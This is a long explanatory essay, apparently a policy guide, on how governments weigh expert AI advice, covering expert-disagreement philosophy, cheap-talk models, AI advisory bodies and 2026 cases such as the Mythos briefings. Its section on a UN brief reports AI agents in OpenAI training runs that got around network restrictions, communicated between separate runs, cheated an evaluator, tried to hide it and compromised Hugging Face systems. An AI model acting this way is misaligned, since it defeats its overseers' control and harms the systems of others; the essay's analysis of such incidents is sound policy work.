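| How Zoe reached her view | Chance she agrees if Omar is right | Chance she agrees if Omar is wrong | Odds after hearing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own tests | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4:1 |
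| Copies Omar half the time, otherwise her own tests | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5:1 |
| Always copies Omar | 1 | 1 | 1:1 |

Goldman showed that the result holds even if Zoe repeats only some of Omar's claims. If she repeats 40% of them but is no more likely to repeat the true ones than the false ones, her agreement still adds no support for them. It does add support if she has separate evidence, or if she looked for flaws in his reasoning and would have spoken up had she found any.

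In AI policy, many experts comment on the same few test reports. Ten professors who have all read the same AISI report are close to a single source on the facts of the test, though they may still disagree in useful ways about what the test means for hospitals.

In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady (2007) accepted that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea but denied that copied opinions are always worthless. He argued that Goldman's formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples are unconvincing. A copier can add something. Zoe, for example, might run no tests but have spent years learning whose tests are reliable, so her choice to repeat Omar rather than somebody else is evidence that he is reliable. Goldman could reply that she isn't a pure copier, because she would be less likely to repeat a careless researcher's mistake.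 If so, the dispute is mostly about how common pure copiers are.

Coady also drew on economists' work on information cascades, in which sensible people ignore their own evidence because of what others have already said. Suppose experts start from even odds and announce their views in turn, and each has private evidence that is right 80% of the time. If Omar and Zoe both say yes, the odds reach 16:1. Lena's evidence points to no, which reduces the odds to 4:1, so she reasonably says yes too. Everyone after her is in the same position, so twenty experts can agree on the strength of two people's evidence.

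Coady defended, with qualifications, siding with the majority of experts, and Goldman accepted that this may be right when nearly all of them agree. A minister can learn more from how many experts agree by collecting their views privately before they confer, as in structured expert judgement.

Reputations and qualifications also depend on other experts' opinions, so they can suffer from the same copying. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, adds that a minister who doesn't know which expert to trust will rarely know which judge of experts to trust. Guerrero notes that some industries have founded institutions and "peer-reviewed" journals to bolster the credentials of people who support their position. There is no equivalent of a medical licence for people who test AI models, so a minister often has little to judge them by except famous employers and widely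 cited papers.

Even an adviser who deserves their reputation may have earned it in a different subject from the one at issue. Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when an expert in one field gives a verdict on a question in another. Levy's example is an expert on the evolution of viruses who tries to judge whether lockdowns do more good than harm. Trespassing is easy in AI, because questions about a model soon become questions about biology, employment or war. Ruth and Omar may both know a lot about safeguards but very little about how hospitals protect their networks.

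### Interests and track records

Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. In that research, 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies' researchers may have distorted their results, or the companies may have paid for studies mainly of their most promising drugs or kept disappointing studies out of print. Any of these would make favourable company research weak evidence for somebody who has only the published studies.

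A finding from an interested source is more persuasive when it goes against the source's own interests. If Ruth tells the minister that her employer's safeguards have a serious flaw, she is disclosing something her employer would presumably prefer to keep quiet. Some caution is still warranted with AI, because a company that calls its model dangerous is also advertising how capable it is.

A decision-maker learns more by asking how strongly an adviser's interests could bias the advice, and in which direction, than by asking only whether the adviser has any to declare. Guerrero points out that nearly every expert has interests beyond money, such as making a name or gaining power. Levy notes that many scientists' salaries depend on winning grants, which is why climate sceptics can accuse the other side of bias too. Omar might need a company's permission to study its next model, or a grant from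 a foundation that worries about AI.

Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence. Today a novice can't judge an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse in 2130, but on the day anyone in the right place can see whether it was correct. Many predictions about new AI models come true or fail within months, so a decision-maker can check them much sooner. As with Cooke's test questions, though, a good record on these predictions is little evidence that an adviser is right about rare disasters.

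Luck also has a large effect on short track records. If a hundred commentators guess at random on five yes-or-no questions, about three will get all five right. Suppose one expert is right 80% of the time and another 60%. After ten questions, the weaker expert has about a 22% chance of scoring at least as well as the stronger one. After 50 questions, that chance is below 2%. These figures assume that the questions are unrelated, which isn't true of predictions about the same trend in AI.

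Huang's *Track Records* used a computer simulation to study what happens when a whole community relies on such records. The simulated scientists tried to work out how often a coin lands heads. Each tossed it once a round, interpreted the results with some error, and could adopt the average opinion of the colleagues whose predictions had scored best. The records were accurate, and everyone could see them.

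On average, these scientists ended up with less accurate beliefs than a group who relied only on their own tosses. Some had good records in the early rounds by luck, and others adopted their opinions. Views soon became so similar that later records were barely any use for telling good scientists from bad. How often a scientist was consulted also became a far weaker sign of being right. When the scientists waited until the 51st round before listening to anyone, their beliefs were much more accurate. Having half of them choose at random whom to consult helped much less.

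The simulation can't show how often this happens, because real researchers do more than guess at random. But the danger is plausible in a young field, where someone who predicted one breakthrough may advise several governments for years afterwards. A minister who must decide within days can seldom wait for 50 results.

Guerrero suggests a second kind of record, which covers how honestly an expert has behaved. Warning signs include quoting opponents out of context, refusing to release data, repeating a refuted claim without answering the refutation, and giving paid opinions that conflict with what the expert has said elsewhere. These signs are better evidence of an expert's sincerity than of their competence, but an official can look for some of them in an afternoon, even in a field too young to have many settled predictions.

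### The case for giving up

Levy argues that novices should stop trying to solve Goldman's problem. He accepts that all five sources are relevant but thinks using them well takes expertise that novices lack. For instance, to discount a consensus, a novice has to know how much scientists in that field should rely on each other. A biologist is right to accept the theory of evolution partly on trust, and an outsider can't easily tell that kind of reliance from groupthink.

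Levy thinks people who check credentials or funding are only extending trust they already have. Someone who trusts the leading universities will trust the experts those universities employ. Climate sceptics do the same with the institutions they trust, so telling them to check more carefully wouldn't help. He concludes that improving the signs people rely on would be better, so that reliable sources are also the most visible and trusted. Societies developed trade associations and regulations to do a similar job as trade grew and buyers no longer knew sellers personally.

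The argument is strong when applied to a citizen with a search engine, but weaker when applied to a government, because a minister can order a new test, demand documents, hire people who understand the subject, and consult the same adviser for years. These powers give the minister evidence that ordinary novices never see, even though the minister is still not an expert. Levy also grants that the criteria filter out some unreliable advice, which is useful even if the most sophisticated frauds get through.

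In *Non experts*, Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023) raise a different problem, that Goldman and his followers assume novices are competent and unbiased. Drawing on a review by the psychologist Hugo Mercier, they note that people more readily accept messages that fit their existing views. A minister who has promised to attract AI companies may notice every gap in Omar's record and none in Ruth's. The minister's staff can partly correct for this by asking Omar and Ruth the same questions in writing.

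Governments can also follow Levy's advice by changing the conditions under which experts speak. Even if a minister can't tell whether Ruth is honest, the government may be able to work out how much she would gain by misleading it, and reduce that gain.

### How much an interested adviser will reveal

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the standard model of this problem. In the model, an adviser knows something the decision-maker doesn't, wants a somewhat different decision, and can make any statement without penalty. Economists call such statements "cheap talk".

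Suppose a regulator has to choose how strict the rules for a new model should be, from 0 (no rules) to 1 (a ban). The adviser knows the right level, x, but the regulator knows only that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the regulator chooses level a, the regulator's loss is (a − x)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The adviser wants the rules to be stricter than x by an amount b, so the adviser's loss is (a − x − b)². A company's adviser would want looser rules, and the results would be the same with the direction reversed.

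The adviser can't credibly report x exactly. If the regulator believed every report, an adviser with b = 0.1 who knew that x was 0.5 would say 0.6. The regulator would learn to subtract 0.1, the adviser would then add more, and soon the regulator could infer nothing about x from the reports.

A vaguer report can survive. Suppose the adviser says "low" when x is below some point c and "high" when it is above. After "low" the regulator's best choice is the middle of the lower range, c/2, and after "high" it is the middle of the upper range, (1 + c)/2. For the adviser to have no reason to lie on either side of c, an adviser who knows that x is exactly c must be indifferent between the two words. The level that this adviser wants, c + b, must therefore lie halfway between the regulator's two choices:

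c + b = (1 + 2c)/4

which gives

c = 1/2 − 2b

With b = 0.1, c is 0.3. The regulator chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". Splitting the range at 0.5 wouldn't work, because the regulator would then choose 0.25 or 0.75. An adviser who knew that x was 0.45 would want 0.55, which is closer to 0.75, and would say "high".

More messages are possible only if the adviser's interests are closer to the regulator's. Each range must be 4b wider than the one below it, so three ranges fit between 0 and 1 only if 12b is less than 1, that is, if b is below about 0.083. The regulator can therefore believe at most two messages when b = 0.1, and at most seven when b = 0.01. When b reaches 0.25, c falls to zero and the adviser would always want to say "high", so the advice carries no information.

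Even two possible messages help the regulator a lot. With no advice, the regulator would choose 0.5 and have an average loss of about 0.083. With b = 0.1 and two messages, the average loss falls to about 0.031. Letting the adviser decide would reduce it further, to b², or 0.01, because the adviser would use exact knowledge and miss the regulator's ideal choice by only 0.1 each time. In this example, handing over the decision is better for the regulator than deciding without advice as long as b is below about 0.29. Few governments could do this lawfully, and it would be reckless unless they knew how large b was, but the example shows that ignoring a slightly biased expert can cause a larger loss than the bias does.

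The model also explains some of the vagueness in expert advice. If an adviser with a known stake says only that a risk is "high", a more precise figure might not be more credible.

### Rivals, penalties and evidence

According to *A model of expertise* (2001), when two biased experts advise in turn and both lean in the same direction, consulting both is never better than consulting one. If they lean in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, and a longer debate with rebuttals may bring out everything they know.

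A regulator who asks two AI companies about a costly new rule will probably get advice biased in the same direction. An insurer or a hospital association would be a better second adviser. But the companies may be biased in opposite directions on whether to withdraw one company's model, since the other could gain its customers.

People reveal less in practice than theory allows. Vespa and Wilson's *Communication with Multiple Senders* reports a laboratory experiment with several advisers in which full disclosure was theoretically possible. The advisers tended to exaggerate, and decision-makers usually got only part of the information.

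*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models advisers who face a deterrent that grows with the size of the lie. The deterrent might be a fine after an audit, the trouble of falsifying records, or a dislike of lying. Advisers in the model still inflate nearly all their claims, but the decision-maker expects this and allows for it. As the deterrent gets stronger, advisers inflate less and come close to telling the truth.

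However strongly exaggeration is discouraged, some of the advisers with the most serious dangers to report will all use the same top labels, because they have no room to exaggerate further. If every worrying AI model is labelled "critical", a regulator can't tell from the label which one is worst. Exaggeration also hurts honest advisers, because when most advisers say "serious" and mean "moderate", one who correctly says "serious" will sound as if the danger is moderate. A regulator can reduce this problem by defining each label in advance and checking a sample of past reports against the definitions.

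Evidence that the regulator can verify is even more powerful. Kartik contrasts cheap talk with models in which advisers can withhold information but can't lie. Suppose five companies have safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 from an independent laboratory, and each may show its score or stay silent. If all are silent, the regulator assumes each has the average score, 50, so the companies with 90 and 70 show theirs. The average of the rest is now 30, so the company with 50 shows its score, and then the one with 30 does for the same reason. Only the worst company is still silent, so the regulator can infer that its score is 10.

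A regulator can infer a bad score from a company's silence when it knows that every company has a score. If some companies might never have taken the test, the regulator can't tell whether a silent company is withholding a bad score or has none. A government that wants silence to be informative therefore has to require the test, not just invite companies to share results.

These models leave out much that matters for AI. Sobel and Crawford's adviser knows x, but Ruth and Omar may both be unsure or sincerely mistaken, and penalties for lying don't correct honest errors. The regulator in their model knows b, while a minister can often only guess at it. The basic model covers a single conversation, so it omits an adviser's wish to be believed next time. It also assumes that people lie whenever it benefits them, although Kartik notes that advisers in experiments often reveal more than cheap-talk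 theory predicts. The models are therefore a reasonable guide to the direction of the effects among real advisers, but not to the exact cut-offs.

### When the regulated company is the main source

Ruth's employer knows more about its model than the government does, and the government may need the company's permission to learn more. Regulators of drugs and aircraft also rely on companies' data, but they can usually require particular tests before a product goes on sale. The UN panel found that in AI, government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share.

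An adviser can mislead without saying anything false by choosing which results to share. Suppose a company runs ten evaluations and two reveal a serious problem. It can hand over the other eight, all of them accurate, and an official who checks every figure will find nothing wrong. The official can make this much harder by asking for a list of all the evaluations before seeing any results. The request works best if the law backs it and employees can safely report omissions.

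A company can also provide too much information. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner used the term "information capture" in 2010 for cases where businesses gain control over a regulator's decisions by submitting so much material that few others have the resources to read it. A 2,000-page safety file on an AI model might contain every important fact and still leave a team of five officials dependent on the company's summary.

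Evidence of how far the industry has influenced AI policy is thin and comes largely from people's impressions. In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues published interviews with 17 specialists about the AI industry's influence on American policy. Fifteen mentioned companies setting the agenda, 13 mentioned lobbying and other advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies' management of information. Such interviews can show which kinds of influence insiders worry about, but not how often a company changed a decision or whether the decision was worse as a result.

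Influence over academic research matters especially here because it can leave the decision-maker without an adviser who leans the other way. Omar is a less useful check on Ruth if he needs her employer's money, computers or approval to do his work. The 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy did not disclose some contributors' ties to companies, which shows how easily readers can overlook such a connection.

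Governments can rely less on AI companies by paying for testing by people whose careers don't depend on the developer, and by giving those testers access to the model that the developer can't withdraw after a bad result. Cutting off contact with companies would be a poor remedy, because officials would lose information that nobody else has. To get a rough idea of how dependent the government is on a company, an official can ask when the government last learned something important that the company would have preferred to hide. If nobody can remember an example, the company may have had nothing to hide, but more likely the government can't see much of what the company does.

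### Questions to ask

A minister with half an hour can put these questions to an adviser, and to any rival adviser in the same words:

- "Which parts of this did you check yourself, and whose work did you rely on for the rest?" If two advisers rely on the same tests, their agreement may leave the odds at 1:1 instead of raising them to 4:1.
- "What would you like me to decide, and what do you or your funders gain if I do?" With a small bias an adviser can still be informative, but in the cheap-talk example nothing gets through once b reaches 0.25.
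- "Who would most like me to decide the opposite, and what is their best argument?" A second adviser with the same bias adds nothing in the theory, so the minister should also hear from that person directly.
- "What other tests did anyone run, and may we see all the results?" Silence is informative only if the minister knows that a result exists.
- "What can my staff verify without you, and what happens to you if it turns out to be false?" Advisers exaggerate less when lies are costly, and they can't exaggerate a result that others can reproduce.
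- "Which of your earlier predictions on this subject can we check, including the wrong ones?" Ten unrelated predictions are a weak guide, and 50 are a fairly good one.
- "Which part of my question is outside your field?" An expert on AI safeguards who answers "how hospitals would cope" has told the minister whom to call next.

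## The bodies that advise governments on AI, compared

Governments get much of their advice on AI from standing bodies rather than from individuals like Ruth and Omar. The people who set up such a body decide in advance who may join it, what its members can examine and who may change what it writes. A minister can learn a lot about the advice from those decisions.

Five bodies are especially prominent in late 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models. The International AI Safety Report and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI review other people's research. The EU's scientific panel helps the European Commission enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

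| | AISI | CAISI | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | British government | US Commerce Department | Britain chose the chair; 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN advise | UN General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | European Commission |
| Access to models | By agreement with companies, often before release | By agreement with companies | None of its own | None of its own | Through the Commission, which can demand information and evaluate models |
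| Who approves the text | The institute, within its ministry | The centre, within its department | The chair | The members, by broad consensus | The panel, for its alerts |
| Speed | Often within weeks of a release | Weeks to months | About once a year, with shorter updates | Annual reports, with briefs in between | Alerts at any time |
| Recommends action? | Advises ministers and developers | Writes voluntary guidelines | No | No, but may list options | Yes, to the Commission |
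| Conflicts of interest | Civil service rules | Federal ethics law | General principles of openness and transparency | Members must disclose interests; none published as of July 2026 | No job or contract with an AI provider; public declarations |

### Testing from inside a government

AISI and CAISI rely on companies to let them test models, because neither has a general legal right to examine a model before its release. A company that dislikes one set of results can be slower to share its next model. Governments can interfere too, as the Trump administration did when it asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI. Access may also differ between countries, as it did with Anthropic's Mythos.

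AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a measurement agency in the US Commerce Department. Testers who work inside a government have fewer officials between them and the minister, so a finding can reach the minister the same day, including details too dangerous to publish.

The drawback is that the testers' employer may already have taken a position. In June 2026, a Commerce Department export-control directive shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). A CAISI scientist who thought the bypass trivial would have had to contradict their own department to say so. Ethics rules for officials handle shares and outside jobs fairly well but don't address the wish to please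 a minister.

### Reviewing the research

Britain commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to chair it. Its advisers from 30 countries can comment on drafts and, if a disagreement persists, have their dissent noted. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes an early case in which the Irish representative objected, in a brief dissent, that the interim report's general tone was "excessively negative". The chair had full editorial control, so the objection could go on record without holding up publication.

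Pouget and colleagues also noted that the interim report used only published sources and had no way to include classified or company data. Using published sources makes the report easier to check, but it can leave out what developers know about their newest models.

The UN panel is newer and covers much more, including jobs, education, human rights and the environment, though the General Assembly excluded military uses. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the panel's *FAQ*. The General Assembly appointed 40 of them in February 2026, with no more than two of any nationality. They first met in March and published their preliminary report on 1 July, after more than 60 online meetings and one three-day meeting in person. The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point.

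Bengio also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel cites the International AI Safety Report several times, including for the evidence dilemma. Because of these links, agreement between the two reviews is weaker evidence for a minister than agreement between two independent ones.

### The climate panel as a model

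The best-known body of this kind is the IPCC, the UN's climate panel. Governments help set its questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries line by line. Representatives of 195 countries take part, and a full assessment cycle lasts six to seven years, according to Oweke's *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

Line-by-line approval is slow, but a government that has agreed to a sentence will find it awkward to dispute it later in a negotiation. Officials also learn the subject while arguing over the wording. But governments can also use the process to weaken a finding. Pouget and colleagues mention accusations that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions about climate impacts for the sake of political compromise. Oweke adds that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

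The same timetable would be too slow for AI. A panel that started a six-year assessment in December 2020 would have planned its chapters almost two years before ChatGPT came out and would be publishing them now.

| | IPCC | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|
| Governments' role in the text | Review drafts and approve the summary line by line | None |
| Who sets the procedures | A plenary of all member states | The panel itself |
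| Main reports | Every six to seven years | Every year |
| Declarations of interest | Confidential, reviewed by a standing committee | Required, but unpublished as of July 2026 |

The UN panel can also issue thematic briefs between its annual reports, which Oweke says undergo less scientific scrutiny.

Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. By his account, the bloc wanted governments to give the panel some guidance on administration and governance, and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution and left the panel to write its own rules. Its forty scientists and other specialists, most of them new to the UN, had to write those rules while working on their first report.

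In 2024, Pouget and colleagues recommended splitting the work. The UN would run a slow, broad process with governments closely involved, and a separate body of independent scientists would report every year on the most advanced systems. They warned that a scientist-led process under the UN might weaken the content on risk without gaining the political support the UN can bring.

The UN chose something close to the design they had warned against. Its panel has the broad scope they wanted, but governments don't help write the reports. This has made the panel fast so far, but it is much less clear whether governments will treat the findings as their own. The next annual report, due for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027, will be a better test of that than the first.

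The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed one possible compromise, in which experts would draft the annual report and a separate advisory council would then review it and add footnotes. If the council could do no more than that, it could record an objection to a finding but not delete it.

### Keeping companies and donors at a distance

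Oweke reports that governments widely agree that the UN panel should be independent of large technology companies. Even so, four of its 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology firms.

There is a case for including such people, because some of the best knowledge of advanced AI is inside companies. But readers need to know the members' interests. The panel requires its members to disclose any that could create a conflict. In July, Tucker and colleagues complained that the preliminary report contained no individual declarations. The report named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much each had given or on what conditions. They wrote that this was "not evidence of capture" and compared the panel's practice with that of other bodies. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations, and the World Health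 Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports.

One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel.

The dispute grew in September, when Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A published list of such ties would have been more useful than a general assurance of independence, because readers could have judged them before a newspaper reported them.

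Conflicts of interest can also be national. When the UN General Assembly appointed the panel's members, Ukraine raised a possible conflict involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

The EU has a stricter rule for its panel. Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one during their term, and their declarations are public, as Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reports. The EU loses some inside knowledge by excluding current employees of companies that supply general-purpose AI models, but the rule is probably worth the loss because the panel helps enforce the law against those companies.

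### A fast brief on the Hugging Face breach

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026. It was about a breach at Hugging Face, which runs a widely used website for sharing AI models. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of both companies' systems. According to the brief, no human directed the individual steps.

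The panel drew on disclosures by both companies, an independent investigation by the research group METR, and wider research. It concluded that more capable systems can be better at finding loopholes and hiding what they do if their goals conflict with what people intended, and that stopping these agents did not show that people could keep control of more capable ones.

In the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio said that three conditions researchers had long warned about had now occurred together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The panel also concluded that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices.

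The members did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when it might happen. They added that this uncertainty was not evidence that AI systems would stay controllable. That is a sound way to interpret a single incident, which shows that agents can do these things but not how often they will.

The panel did all this about two months after the activity ended, while governments were still discussing it. The speed had drawbacks. The brief came out as an "advance unedited version", and the press release printed one sentence of a member's quotation twice. The repetition is harmless, but the same document also states that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". One breach can't support a claim that broad, and the line could easily end up in a minister's speech. An adviser who uses a brief produced this quickly should check the incident reports behind it before repeating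 its strongest claim.

### The EU panel's qualified alerts

The Commission appointed the EU panel's 60 experts on 1 June 2026, as it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. They serve for two years, and at least 80% must come from the EU or a few closely associated countries, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

Under the AI Act, these experts, unlike the UN panel's members, can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They can do this if they have reason to suspect that such a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, or that it meets the legal conditions for "systemic risk", which bring extra duties for its developer. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons.

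The Commission then informs a board of member states. The Commission has the legal power to demand documents from the company, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the company to reduce the risk. In a serious case, it can require the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

The qualified alert has a sensible threshold. The experts need only a reason to suspect a risk, so they don't have to wait for harm to occur. The Commission may act after an alert but doesn't have to.

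The panel does not appear to have sent an alert yet. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, describes the panel's work in some detail but mentions no alerts. Panel members did contribute questions when the AI Office formally requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the breach had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

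An alert would probably have added little there, since its main purpose is to get the Commission to start asking questions. An alert would be more useful if the experts noticed a danger that the Commission had missed or preferred not to pursue. Nobody will know how well the power to issue alerts works until that happens.

### Whether neutral wording hides who is responsible

Some critics think the UN panel's language understates developers' responsibility. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, traces the problem to the panel's definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives" and is "designed" to have some autonomy. It dropped both terms in 2023. The AI Act restored the word "designed". The UN panel's 2026 definition describes systems that "perceive,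 learn and act" and does not mention people.

Salvaggio acknowledges that elsewhere in the report the panel attributes most harm from AI's influence on people to "design and deployment decisions". He thinks the definition undermines this point and that other governments will copy the definition into their policies.

One reason to leave out "human-defined objectives" is that developers train modern systems on data and rewards, and a system can end up pursuing something nobody specified. As far as anyone has shown, no one at OpenAI gave agents the objective of breaking into Hugging Face. But a definition could still say, in half a sentence, that companies build and train these systems.

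Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) make a similar complaint about the September brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the wording shifts blame from the company to the model, and quote the phrase "agent activity caused Artifactory to fail" as an example (Artifactory is a program for storing software). They think OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it, and left harmful shortcuts as the logical route. They would rather see governments hold companies liable than look for a technical fix.

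The brief contains part of the reply to the critics. In it, the panel explains that words like "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, which follows from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". The panel also discusses liability, including how hard it is to prove causation and to decide what counts as reasonable care. To settle either question, a court would need a technical account of what the agents did, so the two approaches are less opposed than the critics suggest.

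An adviser's choice of words can affect policy. A minister who reads that agents broke into a company may fund research on controlling agents, but if the report says that OpenAI ran those agents, the minister may also ask about fines and insurance. An adviser can avoid the problem by naming both the system and the people who ran it.

### Whether a report without recommendations is any use

A minister might reasonably ask how to use a long review that recommends nothing. Presenting only the evidence protects the reviewers' standing with governments that disagree, but someone else then has to draw up the policy options.

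A large country has ministries to do that work, but a small one may have nobody. The UN panel's September brief partly filled that gap by reviewing options from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny. But even a list of options can favour some approaches over others, and Tucker, Dignum and Ericson thought this one gave too much space to technical controls.

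Advisory bodies can also help by supplying questions. In the autumn, the EU panel's members contributed questions to requests that two companies had to answer, without telling the Commission what policy to adopt. A review body without legal powers could do something similar by ending each chapter with the questions that a government should put to developers.

### Whether experts are taking over the voters' decisions

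The philosopher Stephen Turner argued in 2001 that expertise creates two problems for liberal democracy. Citizens are supposed to debate as equals, but they can't do that with experts whose claims they can't check. And a government that pays for a body of experts and endorses their findings gives some opinions official standing, when it is supposed to stay neutral between its citizens' views.

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and government at Harvard, examined scientific advisers to American regulators in *The Fifth Branch* (1990). She found that besides supplying facts, they helped negotiate where science ended and policy began, and so took part in making policy without being elected.

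Both arguments apply to AI, most clearly in the choice of what to study. Tucker and colleagues noted in July that the UN panel had emphasized advanced AI and catastrophic risk and covered the harms of existing systems in much less depth. These priorities matched the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members, and the panel had not explained how it chose them. Pouget and colleagues had already warned that a narrow focus on advanced systems could frustrate countries that worry more about missing out on AI's benefits.

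None of these five bodies makes laws, and ministers are free to ignore them. This only partly answers the objection, because a minister who can't evaluate the findings has little basis for rejecting them. A stronger reply is that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, according to the UN panel. Without public experts, their voters and legislators would mostly rely on the companies, so they wouldn't be debating as equals either.

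Turner thought the public could have good reason to accept the authority of some experts, such as physicists, whose work visibly succeeds. AI advisers have a much shorter record, so they have a weaker claim to that trust.

In a 2003 essay, Jasanoff suggested that governments should ask who framed a problem, who is vulnerable, and who gains or loses. Elected representatives can help answer those questions without changing the evidence. For instance, a parliament could choose the subject of a panel's next brief and leave the experts to write it. This would keep the more democratic part of the IPCC's procedure, in which governments help set the questions, but would not let them edit the answers.

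### Whether bodies without access just repeat the companies

Tucker and colleagues also pointed out an inconsistency in the UN panel's preliminary report. The panel warned that developers run many of the safety tests on their own systems, but its claims about what AI can do relied heavily on evidence from developers or people close to them. The panel did not say how it had corrected for this.

Reviewers can partly correct for a source's bias by comparing accounts from sources with different interests. For the September brief, the panel had accounts from OpenAI, whose agents caused the breach, from Hugging Face, which suffered it, and from METR. If OpenAI had played down what happened on Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face had its own records and a strong reason to object. Nobody outside OpenAI could similarly check what happened inside its training runs, because even an independent investigator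 depends on records the company provides.

An adviser using one of these reviews can note beside each of its ten most important claims who ran the test and who paid for it. If developers ran or paid for eight of the tests, the adviser should tell the minister that along with the claims.

Access doesn't remove the problem entirely. AISI can run its own tests, but only on the models that companies share, and it learns about a company's private training runs mostly from the company. The EU has gone furthest towards replacing voluntary disclosure with legal duties. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request. OpenAI and Anthropic will still describe their own incidents when they reply to the panel's questions, but they will have more to lose by leaving something out.

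## Two cases from 2026: the Mythos briefings and the encryption warnings

Twice in 2026, AI companies told the US government about a danger that most of the people at risk could not examine themselves. In April the danger was a model that could attack computer networks, and in the autumn it was a set of weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet.

### April: the model Anthropic held back

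On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public because it was too good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company gave access to a limited group of organisations, including JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. It also briefed US officials on what the model could do. That week Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large American banks to a meeting about the risk.

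Most of the bank chiefs had only the officials' account of what the company had said. A bank with access to the model could run it on its own software and test each reported flaw on a copy of that software. The other banks could at least ask that bank what it had found.

Britain got access through its AI Security Institute, which published its test results later in April, giving governments everywhere a second assessment from testers with no product to sell. The institute confirmed that the model was unusually capable, but only against small, weakly defended networks.

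The European Union's institutions and most other governments had no access that month. The European Commission's powers over AI developers did not begin until August. A government in that position still had several options:

- It could read AISI's results and ask British officials about anything AISI had left out.
- It could test the best models already on sale, which would show the least that attackers could do.
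- It could ask companies with access to report any flaws in software that its own hospitals and banks used.
- It could tell those hospitals and banks to install updates faster and practise working without their computers, which would help against any attacker.

A country without access to Mythos missed a test report and also could not use the model to look for flaws in software that nobody else used. If its tax office had written its own payment system, for example, no American company was likely to check it.

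The announcement was also good advertising for Anthropic, but the company gave up sales by holding the model back, and AISI's tests supported the main claim. The officials were probably right to call the meeting before those tests came out, because a warning to update software does little harm if the danger turns out smaller than they feared.

### The encryption at stake

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key and to prove who they are. This kind of cryptography relies on calculations that are easy in one direction and extremely hard in reverse. The computer scientist Steve Bellovin explains in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026) that the first practical method, RSA, dates from 1978 and probably depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, a problem people have studied for about 350 years.

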